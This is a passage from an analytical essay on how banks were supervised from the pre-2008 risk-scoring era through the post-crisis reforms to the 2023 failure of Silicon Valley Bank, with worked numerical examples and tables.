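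They wanted supervisors to add two assessments to the score: how the wider economy could damage a firm, and how the firm could damage the rest of the system. They thought regulators were making faster progress on the first.

Black and Baldwin also reported that when some regulators checked old scores, they found that supervisors had routinely overrated firms' management and controls by about 30%. This matters more for a group of banks than for one, because random errors would roughly average out across the group, but if most supervisors are too generous, the regulator will underestimate the risk at most of its banks.

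Black (2012), in *Paradoxes and failures*, considered risk-based regulation alongside three other techniques that had been popular before the crisis: regulating by broad principles, supervising firms through their own internal controls, and enrolling other organisations to help with regulation. Regulators using these techniques could be out of touch or indulgent, and they concentrated on systems and processes that were easy to audit. Enrolling others could also create new vulnerabilities. Credit ratings seem a good example, since UBS and many other banks relied on the same few agencies and so repeated the agencies' mistakes.

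Black argued that regulators needed to understand better how organisations and habits of thought change what a technique does in practice. She did not want them to go back to an adversarial system of commands and penalties. Her argument makes the choice between blaming the method and blaming its execution look less clear-cut, because a method that regulators can be expected to carry out badly is itself flawed.

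### Comparing four countries

If the main problem was too little supervision of each firm, then countries with more of it should have done better. Turner compared Britain with the United States, Spain and Canada and found no such pattern:

| Country | Style of supervision | Condition of banks in early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Many examiners, who checked procedures down to individual loan files | Severe failures |
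| United Kingdom | Small teams, with no permanent staff at the banks | Severe failures |
| Spain | Intensive, and more reliant on rules | Less affected so far |
| Canada | Closer to the British style, with far fewer supervisors per bank than the United States | Less affected so far |

Neither the number of supervisors nor the way supervision was organised explained the results. A single American agency had more than 30 examiners at a bank the size of Citibank at any one time, and two other agencies sent staff as well. A major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the increase the FSA was then making. Spain's central bank supervised its banks, while Canada had a separate agency.

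Turner thought other rules were more likely to have made the difference. Spain had "dynamic provisioning", which made banks set money aside in good years for bad loans that would appear later. Canada required government insurance on any mortgage for more than 80% of a home's price. About 2.5% of Canadian mortgages were subprime, compared with around 20% of new American ones at the peak in 2006. Canada also had a leverage ratio, which limited a bank's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of how risky the assets were rated.

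These explanations were reasonable, but Turner was writing in March 2009, when Spain's troubles had barely begun. Its savings banks had lent huge sums to property developers and home buyers, and more of these loans went bad as the slump continued. In May 2012 the government took over Bankia, a bank created by merging seven savings banks. The following month, other euro-area governments agreed to lend Spain up to €100 billion to rescue its banks, of which it used about €41 billion. The reserves from dynamic provisioning had helped at first but were much too small.

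Spain's experience therefore supported Turner's main diagnosis but counted against one of his examples. Spain supervised individual banks closely and had a rule designed for downturns, yet many of its savings banks still got into trouble through the same exposure to property.

The comparison is strong evidence against poor execution as a general explanation if poor execution means having too few staff. It is weaker evidence if poor execution also includes failing to act on what staff find. At Washington Mutual, American examiners wrote hundreds of critical findings and their agency let the bank carry on, so more examiners would probably only have produced more findings.

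Black and Baldwin acknowledged that Canada and Australia both had well-developed risk-based supervision, and that their banks fared far better than those in other Western countries. Risk scoring clearly does not make a banking crisis inevitable. But a supervisor who cannot see shared exposures may still avoid a crisis if the banks have no fatal exposure in common, and Canada's mortgage rules made such an exposure less likely. Turner blamed supervisors' focus on individual firms, but if supervisors everywhere had that focus, it cannot by itself explain why some countries did better than others. With so few countries and one crisis, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

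But the case for better execution is stronger than the comparison suggests, because supervisors can reduce correlated failure without noticing the correlation. In the example of ten banks that hold the same mortgages, supervisors could make each bank hold more capital and borrow for longer periods. If that cut each bank's probability of being ruined in a crash from 90% to 20%, five or more banks would fail together about once in 1,500 years instead of once in 50. If the FSA had acted on what it knew about HBOS in 2005, and done the same at similar banks, it would also have made the whole system safer.

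But its supervisors would have needed a reason to do all this work, which in the example reduces each bank's chance of failing from 2% to 0.6%. A regulator that accepts some failures, as the FSA did, could decide that a 2% chance was tolerable at any one bank and send its staff elsewhere. The best argument for doing the work at all ten banks is the damage they would cause by failing together, which ARROW's scores did not include.

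## 2009 to 2017: the repairs to bank supervision

After the crisis, governments rewrote much of banking regulation, and most of the changes to supervision addressed a specific failure. Supervisors began testing many banks against the same hypothetical recession, because scoring banks individually had missed their shared exposures. New committees took responsibility for the stability of the whole financial system. The largest banks had to hold more capital because their failure would do more harm, and regulators added simple limits in case the risk weights were wrong. Hardly anyone proposed abandoning risk scores. Supervisors still sorted firms by impact and probability, and most of the repairs added new tiers to the old ones.

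### Acting on what supervisors already knew

The FSA began its repairs in April 2008, a month after publishing the audit of its work on Northern Rock, by launching the Supervisory Enhancement Programme. It planned to hire 280 more people and assign more staff to large, complicated banks. High-impact firms would have a full ARROW review at least every two years; managers had been able to let Northern Rock go three years between reviews. Supervisors would spend less time on a bank's systems and processes, and more on how it made its money and whether that could last. When a bank proposed someone for a senior post, the FSA would check that the person was competent as well as honest.

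This dealt with most of what had gone wrong at Northern Rock. It would have helped less at HBOS, where supervisors knew about the main problems but had stopped pressing the bank to fix them.

In April 2013 the government split the FSA in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising their treatment of customers. Supervisors no longer had to divide their time between the two jobs. The PRA (2013) described its approach as forward-looking and based on judgement, so it could require a bank to deal with a plausible future problem even if the bank had broken no rule. If nothing else would reduce a serious risk enough, the PRA would make the bank change its business model. FSA managers had avoided this for fear of becoming shadow directors.

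Each year the PRA would write to a bank's board about a small number of major risks, and it expected to check for itself that the bank had dealt with them. The FSA had often just asked the bank to confirm that it had done so.

The PRA also put every firm in one of five stages according to how close it was to failing:

| Stage | Supervisors' judgement | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk of failure | Normal supervision |
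| 2 | Weaknesses in finances, risk management or governance | Supervise more closely and set a period for fixing the problems |
| 3 | Significant threats, and the firm may fail unless it acts | Change the management, restrict dividends, limit growth, require more capital |
| 4 | Real and imminent risk of failure | Set a timetable for rescue measures, such as selling assets or the whole firm |
| 5 | Failing | Wind the firm up or use special powers to take it over |

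A firm's stage did not depend on its size, so the arrangement was closer to Canada's than to ARROW. Toronto Centre's guide *Turning Risk Assessments Into Supervisory Actions* notes that many supervisors now use stages of this kind.

HBOS in 2005 seems to fit Stage 2. Its supervisors would then have had to set a deadline for repairs, and would have found it harder to remove items from the bank's list of problems. But by the end of that year they thought its controls were good, so they might well have put it in Stage 1. The PRA's supervisors also chose among possible actions, while APRA's grid in Australia had fixed the response. When the FCA and PRA reported on HBOS in 2015, their first recommendation to regulators was to be willing to intervene even when markets seem calm and politicians have other priorities, and no set of stages can guarantee that willingness.

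Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve after the crisis, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that supervision will fail badly from time to time even when the people in charge want it to be tough. A bank's risks are hard to see from outside, so an agency's leaders also find it hard to tell whether a supervisor has understood those risks. Leaders tend to respond by directing the supervisor's work more closely, which can discourage the independent judgement that made supervision useful.

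The PRA kept impact tiers too. It sorted the around 900 deposit-taking groups it supervised into five categories by how much disruption each could cause. It improved on ARROW's low band by acknowledging, in its definitions of the lower categories, that trouble across a whole class of small firms could be disruptive even if one failure would not be. But a firm's category still determined how much attention it got, and firms unlikely to cause disruption on their own received only basic supervision.

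The PRA originally held a formal internal review of every firm each year. In 2026 it began moving its larger firms to a two-year cycle, as it had already done with some others. The PRA said this would let supervisors and firms concentrate on the main risks, and it would still meet the firms between reviews. Two years was the longest gap the FSA would allow after Northern Rock.

### The same recession for every bank

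In the example of ten banks with the same mortgages, each bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year but a 90% chance if there is a housing crash. ARROW supervisors were trying to estimate the 2%, while a common-scenario stress test estimates something closer to the 90%. Supervisors describe a severe recession, without needing to know how likely it is, then work out what it would do to each bank and add up the banks' capital shortfalls.

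*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) gives the results of the first big American stress test. The test ran from February to May 2009 and covered the 19 largest banking groups, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Each group estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios, one based on the average economic forecast of the time and the other on a deeper and longer recession.

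Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan. In the worse scenario, the ranges were 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages, 15% to 18% for construction loans, and 3% to 4% for mortgages to the safest borrowers. A bank could use a different rate if it had evidence. Supervisors then compared its estimates with their own benchmarks and made the final decision. Projected losses came to 9.1% of all loans over two years, which was higher than American banks' losses in the 1930s.

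| Worse scenario, all 19 groups | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Losses in 2009 and 2010 | 599 |
| Earnings available to absorb them, after additions to reserves | 363 |
| Extra capital that 10 groups needed, as of the end of 2008 | 185 |
| Capital those groups had since raised or earned | 110 |
| Extra capital still needed in May 2009 | 75 |

All 19 banks had met the official capital requirements at the end of 2008, many comfortably. The ten that fell short had enough capital overall but too little common equity (ordinary shareholders' money), which absorbs losses first.

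Supervisors broke with their usual secrecy and published each bank's result. Nine of the ten raised the money by the November deadline, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took more from the government. The test probably calmed investors partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. That promise also made it safer for supervisors to report bad news.

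European supervisors ran similar tests with less success. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing, passed in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October. The test measured whether banks had enough capital to survive a recession, but Dexia ran short of cash because its lenders stopped lending to it.

The Federal Reserve went on to test the largest American banks every year, and the Bank of England began annual tests in 2014. American banks had to submit their plans for dividends and share buybacks along with their test results, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan because of weaknesses in the bank's own forecasting. These annual reviews gave supervisors a regular opportunity to stop a profitable bank from paying out money, which the FSA had rarely tried to do before 2007.

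The main criticism is that annual stress tests become predictable. The scenarios were usually variations on a deep recession with high unemployment and falling property prices. After a few years, a bank could learn which assets did badly in the official calculations and replace them with assets that did well. This makes the bank safer only if the calculations are right. If every large bank makes the same replacement, their holdings also become more alike, which helps create the shared exposures the tests were designed to find.

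The Federal Reserve tried to prevent this by keeping the details of its models secret. Banks complained, with some justification, that they could not plan their capital without knowing how the Federal Reserve would calculate their losses. Varying the scenarios more would help, although a bank's requirement would then change from year to year even if its business had not.

### Comparing many banks on one subject

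In a horizontal review, supervisors examine one subject at many banks at once. The FSA had done this in its thematic reviews of products such as precipice bonds. After 2008, supervisors used the method much more often to examine whether banks were sound.

In the winter of 2008 to 2009, British officials examined several banks in detail to decide which of their assets the government should insure. The FSA found that the banks had put significantly different values on similar securities. A supervisor who saw only one bank's figures could not easily have known that they were generous. The FSA admitted that it had not previously watched banks' accounting choices closely enough.

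The US Federal Reserve set up a committee in 2010 to coordinate its supervision of the largest firms, and from 2012 it reviewed their liquidity together every year. The PRA made comparing each firm with similar ones a standard part of its assessments.

Supervisors often use these comparisons to look for outliers, which will not reveal a mistake that every bank is making. UBS would not have stood out for keeping the top slices of its CDOs, because its competitors were doing the same. The PRA planned to look for shared risks as well as outliers, and to report its findings to the new committee responsible for the whole financial system.

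### Committees for the whole system

Before the crisis, neither the Bank of England nor the FSA had clear responsibility for the financial system as a whole. Paul Tucker, a Bank of England official, called this "underlap", according to the FSA. The government responded by creating the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), made up of Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and outside members. The FPC can recommend that the PRA act and, for certain tools, can order it to.

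In June 2014 the FPC recommended that mortgages of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. Turner had told MPs that an FSA attempt to restrain mortgage lending in 2004 would have caused outrage. Ten years later the FPC's limit met little opposition, perhaps because people still remembered the crisis and because the limit affected few borrowers at first.

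Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members are mostly the heads of the financial agencies. For most problems it can only make recommendations to those agencies. Its one strong power is to place a nonbank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. This power was a direct response to AIG, and the council used it on AIG in 2013, along with GE Capital and the insurer Prudential Financial. In 2014 it added another insurer, MetLife, which sued, and a judge cancelled the decision in 2016.

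Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised AIG and Washington Mutual. It left most of the other agencies in place. The council's members still ran separate organisations with separate powers, so a member who spotted a shared risk had to persuade the others to act.

### Capital that rises in a boom

The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra capital requirement that regulators raise when lending is growing too fast and remove in a crisis. It is meant to address risk that builds up across a whole country, including at banks that look sound. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a rule for deciding its size.

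Regulators first divide borrowing by households and companies by the country's annual output (GDP). The Committee wanted them to count loans from any source, so that banks could not make lending look lower by moving loans elsewhere. They then estimate the long-term trend of this ratio and subtract it from the current figure to get the gap. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. In between, it rises in a straight line:

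buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Here is what the rule would have required in Britain:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Early 2005 | 127.3 | 124.3 | 3.0 | 0.3% |
| Early 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Summer 2007 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Early 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

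Regulators give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase. If they had followed the rule and given a full year's notice, the maximum buffer would have taken effect in the summer of 2007, just as Northern Rock was losing its funding. For the small bank described earlier, with £45 of risk-weighted assets, the buffer would have added £1.13 to its £4 of capital. That would have helped, but it would hardly have been enough to save a badly run bank.

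Britain fits the rule well partly because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises, including this one. Other countries fit less well. In the year before the crisis, Germany's gap averaged about minus 11 and Switzerland's about 1. The rule would have required no buffer for lending in either country, but German and Swiss banks got into trouble over American mortgages.

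Each bank's buffer is an average of the rates in the countries where it has lent, so UBS would have had to hold some extra capital for its American assets. But the buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and UBS's model showed almost no risk in its CDOs. Australia had the opposite problem, because its gap was above 10 every year from 2004 to 2008 but its banks came through the crisis in good condition.

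The last row of the table shows that the rule also called for the maximum buffer in early 2009, when banks most needed to use it. The gap was at its widest then, mainly because the stock of credit was still growing after output had begun to fall. The trend had also risen by more than 14 points between spring 2004 and summer 2007, which shows how heavy borrowing starts to look normal after a long enough boom. The Committee knew about these problems, and told regulators to treat the rule as a starting point and to release the buffer promptly in a crisis. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a good single warning sign across many countries and crises, but accepts that many of the criticisms have merit.

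Regulators could also use their judgement to do nothing, and for years most of them did. The United States never raised its buffer above zero before the pandemic. In Britain, the FPC announced an increase to 0.5% in March 2016, cancelled it in July after the vote to leave the European Union, and tried again in 2017. Döme and Sigmund found in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European regulators followed neither the Basel rule nor the indicators recommended by the EU's risk board.

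A regulator who raises the buffer imposes a visible cost on banks to prevent a crisis that may never happen, and banks can reasonably ask for proof. Some countries now avoid this argument by requiring a buffer in ordinary times, so that they have something to release. *Mondo Visione's Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report (2024)* records that their number is growing.

The BIS also describes a version of the buffer that covers lending to one sector, such as home loans. That version would have suited HBOS better, since the bank's worst exposure was to commercial property.

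### Surcharges for the most important banks

Under ARROW, the attention a bank got had depended partly on its impact. In 2011 the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, went further, deciding that banks whose failure would do the most harm should have to hold more capital, however safe they seemed.

The Basel Committee scores the world's large banks on thirteen indicators and publishes the data every year, according to the *FSB's 2025 list of global systemically important banks (2025)*. The indicators fall into five groups with equal weight: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. Within each group, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for all the banks in the sample. Suppose an invented bank has these shares:

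| Size | Connections | Hard to replace | Complexity | Cross-border | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.32% |

The Committee expresses scores in hundredths of a percentage point, so this invented bank scores 232. Scores from 130 to 229 put a bank in the lowest bucket, with a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets. The invented bank falls in the next bucket, from 230 to 329, and must hold a surcharge of 1.5%. In 2025, 29 banks were on the list. According to S&P Global (2025), Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up that year from a 1.5% surcharge to 2%, while Deutsche Bank moved down to 1%. The FSB (2025) attributed the moves largely to changes in how complex the banks' business was.

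These scores are a better guide to harm than total assets alone. But they are shares of a total, so if every bank doubled its lending to other banks, no score would change, even though a failure would spread much further.

Banks also have a strong reason to stay just below a threshold. If the invented bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its surcharge is $15 billion. Cutting its share of complexity from 1% to 0.85% would lower its score to 229 and its surcharge to $10 billion. Because regulators used year-end figures, the bank might be able to do this by closing some contracts in December and opening similar ones in January.

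Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks do this by studying over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two firms make directly with each other and that count towards the complexity score. They compared how different banks behaved when the surcharges were introduced and found that the scoring system explained about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, an effect equal to 3% to 5% of global activity.

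The Basel Committee has proposed averaging the figures over the year instead. In response, three industry bodies (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) disputed that the evidence was robust. The study used detailed data on individual banks and made a sensible comparison, so it seems more convincing than the objection. Averaging would also put little burden on an honest bank beyond the extra reporting.

By 2017 a large British bank had an impact category and an intervention stage from the PRA, and a surcharge bucket from the international scoring. Using several systems is safer than relying on one, because a bank that officials misjudge in one may still be in a demanding tier of another. But each system has boundaries between its tiers, and firms will try to stay on the less demanding side of them.

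### Limits that ignore risk weights

Most of these requirements were percentages of risk-weighted assets, so they were only as reliable as the weights. The PRA said in 2013 that it was "generally sceptical" of relying on banks' own models to set capital requirements, because banks have an incentive to understate risks and the bias can be hard to detect.

A leverage ratio, like the one Canada already had, avoids the problem by comparing capital with total assets. The FSA called for one in 2009 as a backstop, and the Basel Committee agreed on a minimum of 3% the following year. In December 2017 the Committee added an output floor, which requires a bank that uses its own models to count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what they would be with the regulators' standard weights.

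Suppose the small bank's £90 of loans have a standard weight of 50%, and the rules require capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets. The standard calculation gives £45 of risk-weighted assets, so the output floor is £32.63. Ignoring the differences between types of capital, the bank needs the largest of these three amounts:

| Weight from the bank's model | 10% of modelled risk-weighted assets | 3% of total assets | 10% of the output floor |
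|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £4.50 | £3.00 | £3.26 |
| 25% | £2.25 | £3.00 | £3.26 |
| 15% | £1.35 | £3.00 | £3.26 |

When the model gives the standard weight, the backstops don't change the requirement. When it gives 25%, the leverage ratio on its own would raise the requirement from £2.25 to £3, and the floor raises it to £3.26. If the bank makes its model still more optimistic, the requirement stays at £3.26.

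A 3% minimum is low. HBOS's equity was about 3.3% of its assets at the end of 2007, and Bear Stearns's capital was just over 3% of its assets. Both might have failed the official test, because it excludes some weak forms of capital and counts some off-balance-sheet commitments. Even so, a bank close to ruin could come very near to passing.

When the leverage ratio is the binding limit, it also gives banks an incentive to hold riskier assets. A bank needs as much capital for £10 of government bonds as for £10 of loans to property developers, so it can swap the bonds for the loans without needing more capital. Regulators therefore kept the risk weights and used the leverage ratio alongside them.

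### Planning for a bank to fail

In 2008, supervisors had few good options when a large bank was failing. They could rescue it with public money or let it go bankrupt, as Lehman did. Reformers wanted a way to keep a failed bank's payments and lending going while its owners and lenders took the losses.

The Bank of England now plans in advance how it would handle each bank's failure. A small bank that fails would go through a special insolvency process, in which the deposit insurance scheme aims to pay most customers within seven days. The authorities can sell other banks or move their business to a temporary "bridge" bank. For the largest banks they plan a bail-in, in which they cancel shares and turn some of the bank's debt into new shares.

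Suppose £8 of the small bank's wholesale funding is long-term bonds that the authorities can convert in this way. If the bank loses £6 on its loans, it has £94 of assets and owes £96, so it is insolvent. Converting the bonds reduces what it owes to £88, which leaves it with £6 of capital. The bank can open the next morning with its former bondholders as its owners, and depositors lose nothing.

This works only if the bank has enough bonds of this kind and the authorities can keep its computers, contracts and payments running over a weekend. The Bank of England assesses the larger banks' preparations every two years and publishes the results (PRA, 2023). If it finds a serious obstacle at a bank, that bank has four months to propose a solution. If the proposal is not good enough, the Bank of England must impose a solution.

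American banks write their own plans, known as living wills, for how they would be wound down if they failed. In April 2016, nearly eight years after Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks as not credible. The rejections suggest that the agencies took reviewing the plans seriously, but also that the biggest banks were still not prepared for an orderly failure.

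Resolution plans work best when a single bank fails. If several fail together, there may be no buyer with money to spare, and the pension funds and insurers that own one bank's bonds may also own the others'. Officials would also have to carry out several of these weekend operations at once, though they have never practised one on a bank of that size.

### March 2020

The first severe test of the repairs came when countries closed much of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. Companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars from credit lines that banks had promised them. No large British or American bank failed, and banks generally kept lending. They entered the crisis with far more capital than in 2007, and the stress tests and surcharges very likely helped.

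It is hard to say how much, because governments and central banks prevented most of the losses banks might have suffered. They paid workers' wages, guaranteed loans to companies and bought huge amounts of bonds. The severe recession described in the stress tests did arrive, but households and companies defaulted much less than in the test scenarios.

Regulators did use the countercyclical buffer. On 11 March 2020 the FPC cut Britain's from 1% to zero, which it said would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Several other countries released theirs too. The Federal Reserve had no buffer to release, so in April it made room on banks' balance sheets by temporarily excluding government bonds and banks' deposits at the Federal Reserve from the leverage ratio of large banking groups. It worried that the ratio would make banks unwilling to hold the safest assets while investors were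 selling them in huge amounts.

The worst runs again happened outside the banks. Investors pulled their money out of money market funds that lent to companies and banks, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds, as it had in 2008. In 2014 the SEC had tried to make runs less likely by allowing these funds to charge for withdrawals, or suspend them, if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Many investors seem to have watched that share and withdrawn their money before it fell to 30%.

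## 2018 to 2026: size tiers, Silicon Valley Bank and the new retreat

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter rules in 2010 for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. Supporters of the change in both parties argued that a regional lender with $60 billion in assets should not have to follow rules meant for JPMorgan Chase, which was about forty times as large.

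### Four categories of large bank

The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), known as the tailoring rule, sorted groups with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. A group's category depended on its total assets, cross-border activity, off-balance-sheet exposure, assets outside banking, and short-term wholesale funding.

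| Category | Main test for inclusion | Must hold liquid assets for a month of stress | Federal Reserve stress test | Unrealised losses on bonds it may sell reduce its capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | On the list of global systemically important banks | In full | Every year | Yes |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity | In full | Every year | Yes |
| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion on one of the other indicators | In full or at 85% | Every year | Only if the bank chooses |
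| IV | $100 billion in assets | Not at all, or at 70% if it relies heavily on short-term wholesale funding | Every two years | Only if the bank chooses |

An unrealised loss is a fall in the value of something the bank has not sold. Category IV groups also no longer had to run their own annual stress tests or write a living will for the parent company. None of the five indicators directly measured a bank's deposits above the insurance limit, or how much it would lose if interest rates rose.

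The Federal Reserve also assigned its examiners by bank size. In July 2018 it raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Federal Reserve says it set examination hours for banks between $10 billion and $100 billion partly through a programme called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk. Much like ARROW, the programme aimed to save time at low-risk banks and spend it at high-risk ones.

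### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its tier

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. When investors put large sums into start-ups, the start-ups deposited the money at SVB, and the group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, published that April.

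Supervisors spent less time on SVB while it grew. Their scheduled hours fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. About eight people covered the bank until early 2021, and they generally came from pools of staff who examined smaller banks. The San Francisco Fed then set up a new team, which grew to 20 people.

It would have been better to build that team before SVB crossed the line. Staff told the review that they had held back because senior officials in Washington did not want them to "pull forward" large-bank standards to smaller banks. The new supervisors therefore had to learn about a bank that had already become large, and the rules gave SVB extra time to comply:

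| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the large-bank supervision group |
| June 2021 | Its average assets pass $100 billion, making it a Category IV firm |
| July 2022 | It becomes subject to a liquidity requirement based on its own stress test, and fails the test |
| August 2022 | It receives its first ratings under the large-bank system, six months late |
| March 2023 | It fails |
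| October 2023 | The reduced liquidity rules would have applied |
| 2024 | It would have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test |

A transition of two or three years is reasonable for a bank that grows slowly. SVB had tripled in less time than that.

### Safe bonds and uninsured deposits

SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its mortgage agencies. The bonds carried almost no risk of default, but they lost value when interest rates rose. If a bank pays $100 for a six-year bond that earns 1.5% a year, and new bonds then start paying 4.5%, the fair price of the old bond falls to about $84.50.

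The bank still gets its $100 back if it waits six years. Accounting rules therefore let a bank record a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. But a bank can wait only if its depositors leave their money in. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.75 percentage points at each of four meetings. Tarullo cites an estimate by the economist Andrew Metrick that SVB, which reported $15 billion of equity at the end of that year, would have had minus $3 billion if it had valued its securities at market prices.

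About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The figure for all American banks was about 45%. Many of the bank's depositors also knew one another and took advice from the same investors, so they were likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

SVB's managers removed hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates. When their model showed that the bank had breached its limit for interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay. They also made their liquidity stress test less conservative. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed.

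Supervisors had 31 findings open against SVB when it collapsed, about three times as many as at similar banks. On the Federal Reserve's list, 13 of these concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, and one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk, which supervisors had not considered material at SVB until late that year.

SVB's ratings stayed high for a long time. In May 2021 supervisors gave it the best possible score for liquidity. One measure they commonly used treated most ordinary deposits as stable, even very large uninsured ones. In November 2021 a new supervisory team found serious weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity, but some staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a satisfactory rating they had given only in July. In August 2022 supervisors downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017 in any category. They then spent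 more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. By comparison, depositors withdrew about $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

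### Why a Category IV bank needed a systemic-risk exception

American law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank at the least cost to the deposit insurance fund, so uninsured depositors may lose money. The law allows an exception if the least costly method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President. On 12 March they used the exception for SVB and for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. All depositors at both banks got their money back. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, so they did not have to sell the bonds at a loss.

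The 2019 rule had treated SVB as a bank whose failure would do limited harm, which might have been true if no other banks had resembled it. When SVB collapsed, depositors looked for similar banks, a reaction Tarullo calls reputational contagion. American banks together had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2022, according to the FDIC, and several regional banks, like SVB, relied on large uninsured deposits. This contagion can spread between banks that have no contracts with each other, so a supervisor who mapped what banks owed one another would have missed it.

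Signature had grown quickly and taken many deposits from cryptocurrency firms. In its report, the FDIC blamed the bank's failure on its exposure to cryptocurrency and its overreliance on uninsured deposits, according to Fortune (2023). Signature was also exempt from most of the stricter rules because they applied to holding companies and it did not have one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains. Legal form still determined how strictly regulators treated a large bank, as it had with AIG and the investment banks.

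Depositors also ran on First Republic, a San Francisco bank known for its mortgages to wealthy customers. It had more uninsured deposits and interest-rate risk than the average bank, though less of both than SVB. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it in March to restore confidence, but regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. Tarullo thinks it might well have survived if the other two had not failed.

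First Republic failed even after the government had protected every depositor at SVB and Signature, which suggests that the danger of a wider run was real, though nobody can prove that the exception was necessary. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that contagion from SVB had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. A size tier could hardly have allowed for those consequences, because they depended on how many other banks had the same weaknesses.

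### Weak rules, slow supervisors or distracted ones

The April 2023 review put part of the blame on the 2018 law and the tailoring rule. The Federal Reserve calculated that, under the old rules, SVB would have had about 83% of the liquid assets it needed in February 2023, a shortfall of roughly $14 billion. The old rules would also have required SVB to count unrealised losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, which would have cut its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%.

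These figures are weaker evidence than they might seem. An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the first day's withdrawals, and 10.4% was still well above the minimum. The old capital rules would also have left out the much larger losses on bonds that SVB meant to keep. SVB would have faced a Federal Reserve stress test every year from 2020, but the severe scenarios of that period assumed very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's better argument is that stricter rules might have led SVB to buy different assets. Even this is uncertain, since the full rules would have applied only because of SVB's foreign business, which it might have kept small to avoid them.

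The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the focus on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases. Those caused the losses, but they hurt every bank with long-term bonds, and most of those banks survived.

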